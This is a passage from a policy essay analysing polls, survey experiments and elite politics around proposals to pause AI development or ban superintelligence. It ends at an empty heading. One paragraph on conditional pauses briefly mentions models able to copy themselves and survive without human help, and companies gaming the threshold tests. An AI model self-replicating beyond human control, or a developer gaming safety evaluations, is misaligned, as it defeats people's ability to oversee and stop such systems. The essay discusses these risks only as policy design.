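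Even the one effect could be luck. Three articles and two statements make six tests, so the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, even if none of the articles had worked. The results also don't show that Musk was more persuasive than Hawking, because a clear result and an unclear one may not differ much. The race counterframe may be stronger than the nationalist article's weak result suggests, because the people who read no article had also just learned that an arms race was starting, so all four groups had heard part of the counterframe.

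The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many respondents apparently didn't see arming and cooperating as opposites, and 29% of those who wanted to cooperate with China also wanted more military AI. But the cooperation statement mentioned joint research and common safety standards, which are easier to combine with competition than an agreement to stop. The result therefore may not mean that campaigners can ask for such an agreement without first talking people out of competing with China.

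Later evidence on such messages is very limited. Two randomized pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, tested two exercises. One asked people to consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and the other asked them to imagine being a president who must decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. With 20 people per group and answers that typically vary by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about 0.9 points either way. Average support for cooperation was already around 6 out of 7, so it could rise by only about one point, an increase the pilots could hardly have detected.

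### Experiments on who joins the agreement

Two much larger conjoint experiments varied the design of AI rules, but neither included a pause as an option. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom between June and August 2024. The proposed international rules differed in how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who would lead the drafting, how the rules would be enforced and what problem they would address.

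Broad participation had the strongest effect on people's choices. Respondents also liked some forms of enforcement, and in every country they preferred United Nations leadership to alternatives that included the United States and China. This is the best available evidence that promising a "mutual" and "verifiable" halt would make it more popular, but it is indirect. An agreement among 160 countries could still leave out China, and penalizing violations is different from detecting them.

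The preference for the United Nations is awkward for the draft treaty on superintelligence, which gives the United States and China the leading roles. That may well be more practical, since their participation matters most. But campaigners who want popular support might do better to emphasize how many countries would join rather than who would run the agreement.

The second experiment asked whether people want international rules at all. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

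- whether the purpose was to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

Across all seven countries, respondents chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, and it was strongest for warfare. Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules. In the two countries that lead in AI, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

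Interest was lowest in the United States and China, the two essential members of a treaty, but this may not mean that people there would oppose one, because the proposals didn't say who else would be bound. An American who read "international level" might have imagined an agreement with China, an agreement with Europe that China ignored, or a United Nations office with power over American companies, and she might want only the first. Gallego and colleagues offered respondents only international proposals, so their results don't settle whether Americans or Chinese people would prefer national ones.

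Neither experiment varied whether China in particular takes part, and no published experiment seems to have offered people the same AI pause with and without China. A clause about China could matter more than the choice between "pause" and "ban" if opposition to a pause comes mostly from fear of stopping alone, though it might change nothing if people don't believe that China would comply.

### How polls put China in the question

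Polls show that Americans care about leading in AI, but how much they seem to care depends on the scale and on which answers count as "important", so advocates on either side can find a figure that suits them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important. But 44.5% of RAND's respondents chose a 9 or a 10, nearly the same as Pew's share for its top two answers.

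The percentages also rise when a question describes a threat and asks for no sacrifice. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 69% of 1,978 registered voters said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, uses the poll to promote a single national policy on AI. People can be concerned about China winning and just as concerned about losing control of AI. In a September 2026 poll for the Associated Press that asked about several goals, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

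Trump's version of the counterframe relies on an American lead that few Americans believe exists. Pew Research Center found that 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI and 36% thought China was, while 18% saw the two as equal and 33% weren't sure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by contrast, puts American models about seven months ahead. A voter who thinks China is already winning may fear a unilateral pause even more, since her country would fall further behind. A mutual halt might also appeal to her more than to an official who believes the United States has a lead to lose.

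Some pollsters have asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to manage potential risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The pollster had no obvious reason to want this result. But the question gave each option's benefit and not its cost, so voters could choose caution without accepting that China might take the lead. "A careful approach" is also much milder than a halt.

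Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean losing the lead to China. Swartz doesn't give the percentage, but writes that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that trade-off. A year earlier, most voters had also told the firm that they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development. Together, the surveys suggest that most voters want both safety and the lead, but put safety first when the two conflict. The 2026 survey asked about regulation rather than a pause.

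The largest measured effect of the counterframe comes from an undated survey by America's New Majority Project, which asked the same Americans twice about the pace of AI development:

| Preferred policy | At first | After considering the threat of China leading in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. Under the heading "How to use this data", the project advises that the threat "can soften support for restrictions", so it had a use in mind for the result. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the argument about China and how much from respondents guessing why they were being asked the same question again. The shift is still large enough to take seriously. Among people who picked a side, 78% wanted limits at first and 60% did afterwards.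 The first figure is close to Fox's 8 in 10, although Fox's question mentioned China. Naming China in one of the answers may reduce support for limits much less than making people think about China, as an opponent would in a real campaign.

### Why shared standards got only 55%

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 55% of respondents supported the United States working with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, while 26% were opposed and 19% were unsure. Support was 10 points lower than for formal safety reviews at home, even though shared standards are a much smaller demand than a pause.

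Part of the gap between this 55% and Fox's 8 in 10 comes from the 19% who weren't sure. Among those who took a side, 68% backed shared standards. The rest of the gap may be because voters first read opponents' argument that international agreements could constrain American development, give foreign governments influence over US companies and slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Voters read all three objections together, so we can't tell from the poll whether China was the one that mattered. Those who dislike foreign influence on American companies might oppose an agreement even if China signed it.

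The question also described an agreement that doesn't include China. Supporters spoke of coordinating with allies, and opponents said that China would carry on. So the 55% is the share of voters who would accept standards shared with allies but not China, after hearing that objection. A mutual agreement would remove the objection and might gain support, but it would raise the question of whether China would comply. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. These people have good reason to want verification, but the survey doesn't show how many of them would trust inspectors.

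Support for shared standards was weakest among Republicans, with 49% in favor and 33% opposed. The AI Policy Institute's report includes a chart headed with the claim that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but the chart leaves out shared standards.

Rivalry with China can also increase support for restrictions. In the same poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Among all voters, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. The data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also includes export limits. These limits address the race by slowing China down, and Republicans would probably accept them more readily than a treaty, but they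 may also make China less willing to sign one.

### What people in China have told pollsters

A mutual halt would need the agreement of both the American and Chinese governments, but nearly all the polling on the race covers Americans. The Chinese evidence is small and mixed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the 2,036 Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7. But their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), and they wanted the rules to be national. They also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, so some of their agreement may reflect a general tendency to give high ratings.

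Students at China's two leading universities seem less worried about AI than the American public. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students were also less supportive of a six-month pause than respondents in American polls. Many future officials and engineers will come from these universities, so the students' views may matter more to Chinese policy than the average citizen's. But they don't represent the Chinese public, and AI has changed a great deal since the survey.

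Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* used parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival country least. The European Union, technology firms and research institutes fell in between. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticize their government to a pollster, which could inflate their reported trust in it, but Americans showed the same pattern without this problem. The results suggest that an inspector from a third party might be easier to accept than one from the rival country.

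None of these studies asked Chinese respondents whether they would support a halt if the United States stopped too, or how they would respond to the warning that stopping would let America win.

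## Messengers, parties and polarization

Party cues could strongly affect support for an AI pause, because many American voters have opinions about Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump but have never formed one about superintelligence. Pollsters usually describe an AI policy without saying who supports it, and both parties' voters tend to give similar answers. Those answers may not predict opinion well once politicians have taken sides.

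### How a policy becomes partisan

Polarization usually starts when a well-known politician adopts a policy that few voters have thought about. Politicians in the other party then oppose it, because they disagree or because they gain from the dispute. People learn from news coverage which side each party is on. Many voters follow their party's cue, and a gap opens between the parties in the polls. Politicians who agree with the other side now risk annoying their own voters, so fewer do it and the cue gets clearer.

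In the autumn of 2026, the proposed ban on superintelligence was near the start of this process. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quoted him saying candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

But the parties hadn't taken opposite sides on AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause, while Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worried that Vice President JD Vance might endorse such a moratorium before the leading Democrats did. Republicans in Congress also disagreed among themselves. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*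 (Toscano and Stone, 2026) points out that the party's leaders twice failed to pass a measure that would stop states from regulating AI.

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), the political scientists James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus studied how party cues affect opinions. They ran two survey experiments, one on offshore oil drilling and one on a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Participants read arguments for and against the policy. The researchers varied the strength of each argument, so that sometimes the supporters had the better case and sometimes the opponents did. They also told some participants that the parties took different sides but weren't far apart, told others that the parties were far apart, and told the rest nothing about the parties.

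Participants tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their own party's position, when they didn't think the parties were far apart. When they learned that the parties were far apart, they followed their own party and paid much less attention to which argument was better. They were also more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

The arguments were the same in each case, so the description of the political fight alone changed how people used them. If this carries over to AI, a headline that describes the parties as bitterly divided over a pause could erode a bipartisan majority more than a good argument against the pause would.

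In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) reports survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election that attached John McCain's or Barack Obama's name to a policy and measured the effect on each party's voters. People turned against a policy when they learned that the other party's candidate supported it, but their own candidate's support didn't persuade them. In another experiment, President George W. Bush's name lowered support among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. Party labels had much less effect than leaders' names.

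The two studies differ on whether people follow their own side or mainly react against the other. This may be partly because Druckman and his colleagues described where both parties stood, while Nicholson gave people a single name. Nicholson's result is more discouraging for an AI pause, because it implies that Sanders's name would reduce Republican support for the proposal without increasing Democratic support. On the other hand, Trump's enthusiasm for the AI race might make Democrats keener to slow it down. Either effect would widen the gap between the parties.

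### What official opposition did to support for the nuclear ban treaty

The closest experiment on an international prohibition concerns the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that the US government opposes. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) surveyed 1,219 people to test whether official criticism could turn Americans against a treaty that most of them liked. A control group read no criticism. Three groups read a reason that US officials had given for rejecting the treaty, and another received a group cue, which signals that other people oppose the treaty without giving an official's argument.

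Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis with the original data and got the same results. In the control group, 72.3% of women and 57.9% of men wanted the United States to join, or about 65% overall with equal numbers of each. The last column below shows the replication's standard errors multiplied by 1.96.

| What respondents read | Change in support for joining, in points | 95% interval |
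|---|---|---|
| Officials: the treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −27.9 to −10.3 |
| Officials: the country needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −25.8 to −8.2 |
| Group cue | −10.4 | −19.2 to −1.6 |
| Officials: the treaty undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −17.0 to +0.2 |

Either of the two strongest messages would have reduced a majority of about 65% to a minority of 46% to 48%. Daarstad and colleagues describe all four effects as statistically significant, but given these standard errors, the last one narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

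The same officials delivered three of the messages, but the effects ranged from 8 to 19 points, so the argument mattered as well as the messenger. The experiment didn't measure how much the officials' authority added, because no participants read the same arguments without a source. Participants also saw no reply from the treaty's supporters, which probably made the losses larger than they would be in a real debate.

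Democrats responded most to the argument about enforcement and Republicans to the one about security. Daarstad and colleagues found a bigger contrast between women and men. The security argument cut support for the treaty by 27.6 points among women and 7.5 among men, so women went from 14 points above men to nearly 6 points below. The message about the Non-Proliferation Treaty lowered women's support by 20 points and seemed to raise men's by 2.9. Daarstad and colleagues treat this rise as real, but it is small enough to be chance. Women's support fell more than men's under every message, perhaps partly because it started higher, but that doesn't explain differences this large.

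None of the messages did much to change people's views of nuclear weapons themselves. Respondents could still want a world without the weapons while turning against one way of getting there. So an official who wants to defeat an AI pause may not need to convince anybody that superintelligence is safe. It might be enough to say that nobody could enforce the pause. An AI treaty would be open to that objection until its supporters could show how inspections would work.

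### Party gaps on AI

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters from different parties disagreed about AI much less than they do about most issues. The table below shows the share of each party's voters who supported each measure. Where voters chose between two options, the figure is for the option in the first column.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
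| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Mandatory standards, against no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Government-led standards, against company-led ones | 67% | 61% | 6 |
| No local data center, against one without AI rules | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% | −2 |
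| National-security testing | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | −11 |

The AI Policy Institute calls these differences negligible and names export controls as the widest gap in the study, but its figures show a wider one on data centers. Only these two gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce. The smaller ones may not reflect any difference between the parties. About 339 respondents were Republicans. If about as many were Democrats, a gap like the one on government-led standards has a margin of error of roughly seven points from sampling alone. The institute's weighting increases its full-sample margin from 3.1 points to 4.2, and the same proportional increase would bring the margin for the party gap to nearly ten.

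The direction of the gaps is more informative than their size. Republicans scored higher when a measure was about security or adversaries, and Democrats scored higher when the government would write the rules or a company wanted to build something locally. Voters may have responded to these familiar party themes without anyone mentioning a party. Support for a pause could therefore lean Democratic if the pause depends on a new federal agency and Republican if it depends on keeping AI out of China's hands.

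Surveys that present arguments for and against a policy have also found the parties close together. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides of each proposal before they answer, and has experts on each side review the material. In one such survey by the university, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported making companies disclose on request how they trained AI that makes decisions. Most respondents also found the case against the rule convincing, so hearing an opposing argument doesn't have to split people by party. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue", although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to look after the public's interests.

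The gap is much larger when people are asked how the government has performed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. This 24-point gap is about five times the one on mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

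Republicans probably weren't asking for less regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the government had done too much. The main difference was that 39% of Republicans thought the current amount was about right, compared with 14% of Democrats. Some Republicans who wanted stricter rules probably didn't want to tell a pollster that President Trump's government hadn't done enough.

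The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. About 22% in each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI, but only 6% or 7% thought so on immigration. The center takes this to mean many people don't yet see AI as an issue that separates the parties.

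People who mostly agree about AI rules differ widely, by 65 points, on which politician they would trust to write them. The question was about the politicians rather than a policy they support, so it didn't test the effect of a party cue. But it does show that many voters already trust a politician whose side they could take if AI policy became a partisan dispute.

The gap between the parties had barely changed by summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that between mid-June and mid-July, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. Independents had been at 72% in the spring, but that survey included only 115 of them, so the drop could be due to chance.

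Over the same months, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%. By then, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed, and both New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. An AI issue had become much more prominent without the parties taking opposite sides. Data centers may be unusual because people can judge noise and electricity bills for themselves, unlike the danger of superintelligence, and so need fewer cues from their party.

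### An experiment with an invented politician

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examines why parties had given AI so little attention. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents read either a statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. In one version, the politician promised growth and new jobs and proposed policies to promote AI and automation. In another, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions and proposed to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

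Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Respondents could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements, or decline to sign. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Among people who chose a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to pick the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both mobilization and polarization, and that politicians have good reason to hesitate before campaigning on it.

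The conclusion is broader than the results. The pessimistic statement, which is the most like a pause campaigner's message, didn't make people less willing to sign a petition. It didn't make them more willing either, which is a problem for campaigners who expect fear about jobs to mobilize people. About 43% of the whole sample intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements mostly changed the minds of people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic statement, for instance, reduced demand for intervention among pessimists. Party cues usually have the opposite effect, because people discount what the other side tells them. The likely reason for the difference is that the politician was fictional, so respondents had nothing to hold against him and could consider what he said. They also had to answer questions about the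 statement correctly before they could continue, whereas real voters often see only a name and a headline.

In the experiment, people who had no party cue moved modestly toward a politician's argument about AI. This can't show how they would respond if the speaker were Sanders or Trump. None of the petitions asked for a pause, and respondents answered nearly two years before Sanders proposed his ban.

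### Who backed the Sanders-Casar proposal

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal soon after they announced it in September 2026. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, while 25% opposed this. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

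This is the best-known evidence that a ban has support in both parties, but its meaning depends heavily on what voters heard first. Common Dreams gives the percentages but not the wording, and its article doesn't indicate whether the question named Sanders or Casar, or whether voters read any argument against the bill. The article introduces the party figures by noting that two progressives had proposed the bill, so a reader could easily conclude that 63% of Republicans had knowingly sided with Bernie Sanders. If the question named him, the result would be remarkable and would mean that Nicholson's findings don't apply well to AI. If it didn't, the 63% shows that Republicans liked the policy before they knew who had proposed it.

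The question also combined a pause with a ban, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either one alone. The nine-point party gap is probably real. If the sample included about 520 voters from each party, the margin of error on the gap would be just under six points.

Adding up the parties shows why the overall figure is a bad place to look for polarization. If a party makes up a share w of the electorate and its support changes by x points, total support changes by

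w × x

Suppose that Republicans are 40% of voters and that Trump's opposition lowered their support by 17 points, as much as the security argument lowered support for the nuclear treaty. Republican support would fall from 63% to 46%, and the bill would no longer have a majority in both parties. But total support would fall by only 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 points, to about 61%, which still looks like a comfortable lead. If Democrats were also 40% of voters and their support rose by 17 points in response to Trump, the total would stay at 68%, and a campaigner who watched only the total would miss the loss of Republican support.

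### Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry

The organizers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence took a different approach to party cues, gathering such a wide range of messengers that no side could claim the proposal. The Future of Life Institute highlights signatories including Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who led the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed. Other signatories include eight Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Stephen Fry, the singer Kate Bush, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan.

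The institute presents the mix of signatories as evidence that AI is bringing left and right together, and asks who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same letter. The signatures show that people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on one sentence, but we can't tell from counting them whether seeing those names together persuades anyone else.

Naming Bannon and Rice together could raise or lower support for the Statement. A conservative who sees Bannon's name may decide that the Statement isn't a left-wing project, and Rice's name may similarly reassure a liberal. But if Nicholson is right that people ignore their own side's leaders and react against the other side's, the pairing could reduce support among both conservatives and liberals.

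The nearest evidence on mixed backers comes from Bolsen, Druckman and Cook's *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*. In a survey experiment on an energy law, people reasoned less like partisans when they were told that some members of each party backed it. Consensus between the parties didn't have this effect. This is encouraging for the Statement, whose supporters are a mixture of individuals rather than two parties acting together. But an energy law is a more familiar subject than superintelligence, and "some Republicans and some Democrats" is much blander than Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. If leaders' names provoke people more than party labels do, a campaign might do better to say that its supporters are politically mixed than to name the famous ones.

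A direct test would need four groups that read the same one-sentence Statement. One would see no names, one would see Bannon's, one would see Rice's and one would see both. If S is the share who support the Statement in each group, the extra effect of putting the two together is

S(both) − S(Bannon) − S(Rice) + S(no names)

A positive result would mean that the pairing does more than the two names would do separately. The test would need a large sample because this calculation combines the sampling error of all four groups. With 500 people in each group and support near 60%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 8.6 points. Reducing it to three points would take about 4,100 people per group, and testing whether the pairing works on both Republicans and Democrats would take even more.

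Even a positive result might not last once serving politicians took sides. Bannon, Rice, Mullen and the seven former members of Congress were all out of office when they signed. None could commit a party to the Statement, so voters could learn little from their names about what position either party would eventually take.

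## How officials, companies and experts receive the names

Elites (officials, legislators, company leaders, experts and journalists) mostly have to give their views on an AI pause in public, so supporting one is riskier for them than for a voter answering a poll. A senator who endorses a pause can expect questions about how anyone would enforce it and why she agrees with Bernie Sanders or Steve Bannon, and the AI industry may spend money against her at the next election.

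In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that people can't control. Only one answered directly, none endorsed the idea and almost nobody criticized it. About half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data center bill and declined to comment on halting the technology. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing the idea when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" In most polls a clear majority of Americans backed some kind of pause, so fear of the average voter doesn't explain why so few answered directly.

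### The same word in Congress and in the states

The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide moratorium on data centers in October 2025. Mitch Jones, its policy director, recalls in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that people mostly "out of hand dismissed" the idea. Sanders became the first member of Congress to back it later that year, when most of the Democrats reporters asked opposed it. He and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026.

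Some Democrats attacked the data center moratorium bill almost at once. Senator Mark Warner, whose state of Virginia has more data centers than any other, called a moratorium "idiocy" that same day and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote that "a moratorium is China First", Fox News reported. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reports that Fetterman also agreed with Trump's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that it would be a "surrender flag", and that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. In May the bill still had little traction in Congress and had exposed divisions among Democrats, Deseret News (2026) reported. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had planned to introduce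 the House version within weeks, but her office announced it only on June 24.

A gentler name, "pause", was already in use. Senator Bernie Sanders's office had described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", and Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, that it would "pause" new data centers until national safeguards existed. Warner and Fetterman objected to stopping while China continued, and they could have made the same objection to a pause.

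The word "moratorium" did better in the states. By April, at least twelve states had proposals for a moratorium, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). Maine's passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. By August, New York had adopted a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. By then, Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium", and Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate in Pennsylvania, supported a "pause".

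A state moratorium is easier for a politician to defend than a federal one. Officials can enforce it by refusing permits, and nobody can argue with much conviction that China will win because Pennsylvania stopped building data centers for a year. The voters who benefit live nearby, and a Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community. But a state moratorium, like a city's, does little to slow AI. Warner therefore probably objected to the federal bill because of its reach, and a different name would not have removed that objection.

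The momentum in the states was also weaker than the number of proposals suggests. Jones, who described it as growing, works for the group that started the campaign. Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks these proposals, said in March that the bills making progress were generally modest and mostly helped state governments gather information. Some on the left also disliked the approach. Jacobin called blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and argued that the real challenge was building democratic oversight of how AI develops.

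### The case against asking for a pause

In 2023 there was a proposal for AI campaigners to copy the approach of people who oppose new houses in England. Those people ask for homes that local people can afford, that suit the village and that don't disturb birds, and they rarely campaign against housebuilding itself. One of their most effective organisations is called the Campaign to Protect Rural England. Developers who can't meet the conditions don't build. Under the proposal, AI campaigners would stop asking for a pause and instead demand independent safety audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risk and compensation for people who lose their jobs to automation. A company that couldn't prove its model safe would not be allowed to release it.

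Voters would probably like conditions better than a ban, since they preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21% in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Conditions are less likely to win over elites, who have lawyers to read them. Reason's writer found a ban on today's leading models in the Sanders-Casar bill's list of "precursor" traits, and an industry lobbyist would examine an audit that no company could pass just as closely. The comparison with housing has other weaknesses. Building firms are less powerful than AI companies and have no Chinese rival to point to. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops also often won while saying plainly what they opposed.

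A second proposal from 2023 would delay the pause until a model reached a dangerous level on a standard test, for example by completing, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps it would need to copy itself and survive without human help. The developer would then have to stop development until it could show that the model wouldn't cause the harm in question. Supporters of this kind of conditional pause expect it to meet less resistance because nobody has to stop anything they are already doing. Researchers would also have more powerful models to study when the pause began.

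Supporters of a pause that begins only when a model reaches a set threshold concede that it is harder to explain, which matters if a campaign gets only about five words of the public's attention. Companies might also learn to game the tests. The threshold has to be set early enough that a model reaches it before it can do serious damage during training or testing. The delay appeals to legislators because the burden falls later, perhaps on someone else, but future legislators would have a strong incentive to move the threshold when a popular product was about to reach it.

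Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, makes a broader case in *Press Play To Continue*, written about a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. His subtitle calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", and he addresses people who already think AI could cause a catastrophe. He argues in part that the present situation is better than they realise, because a shortage of hardware keeps progress gradual, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that if a pause broke up this arrangement, AI development would restart later under worse conditions.

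Sanders has attracted sympathy for the moratorium from Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon on the right, which campaigners see as proof of broad appeal. Leicht thinks most members of Congress see two fringes agreeing and treat that as a reason to stay away. He points out that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made no progress. A moderate who wants to look sensible about AI can then attack the moratorium to show that her own bill isn't against technology. Fetterman did something like this when he said that the country could have "appropriate guardrails" without handing AI to China.

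This is a problem for the organizers of the 2025 Statement, who recruited signatories as different as Bannon and Susan Rice. Voters may find such a list reassuring while legislators find it alarming. But Leicht's explanation isn't the only one, since Warner and Fetterman talked about China, which would be a reason to oppose a moratorium whoever proposed it. The same sort of alliance also helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Leicht accepts this but thinks groups with different aims can block a bill much more easily than they can write one.

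He also expects that if any pause passes, it will be the wrong version. Groups worried about jobs, electricity bills or corporate power have more political influence than those worried about extinction, so they would get their way on the details. Politicians would want a success before the presidential primaries and would put off the slow work of negotiating a treaty. The United States would then halt alone, and money, chips and researchers would gradually move elsewhere.

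The made-up numbers used earlier for the race with China show what this argument depends on. Racing was worth −18.4 points, stopping alone −28 and a mutual halt 0. So compared with racing, a mutual halt gains 18.4 points and stopping alone loses 9.6. If q is the chance that a pause, once adopted, includes the rival, then campaigning for one is worthwhile only when

q × 18.4 > (1 − q) × 9.6

which means that q must be above about 34%. Leicht evidently thinks q is low. His opponents reply that the president and the national security establishment would never accept a unilateral halt and would insist on negotiating an international one, which would make q high. That seems optimistic, since they could also simply block the pause. The other way to disagree with Leicht is to deny that stopping alone is worse than racing. In the version of the example where racing raises the chance of losing control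 to 30%, stopping alone comes out slightly ahead, and q no longer matters.

Leicht prefers to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build a system of independent audits and fix the problems they reveal. Centrist legislators could support all of this today. The plan leaves open what should happen if an auditor concludes that a model is too dangerous to develop further. Presumably the answer would be some kind of halt, even if it went by another name.

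### What pause campaigners reply

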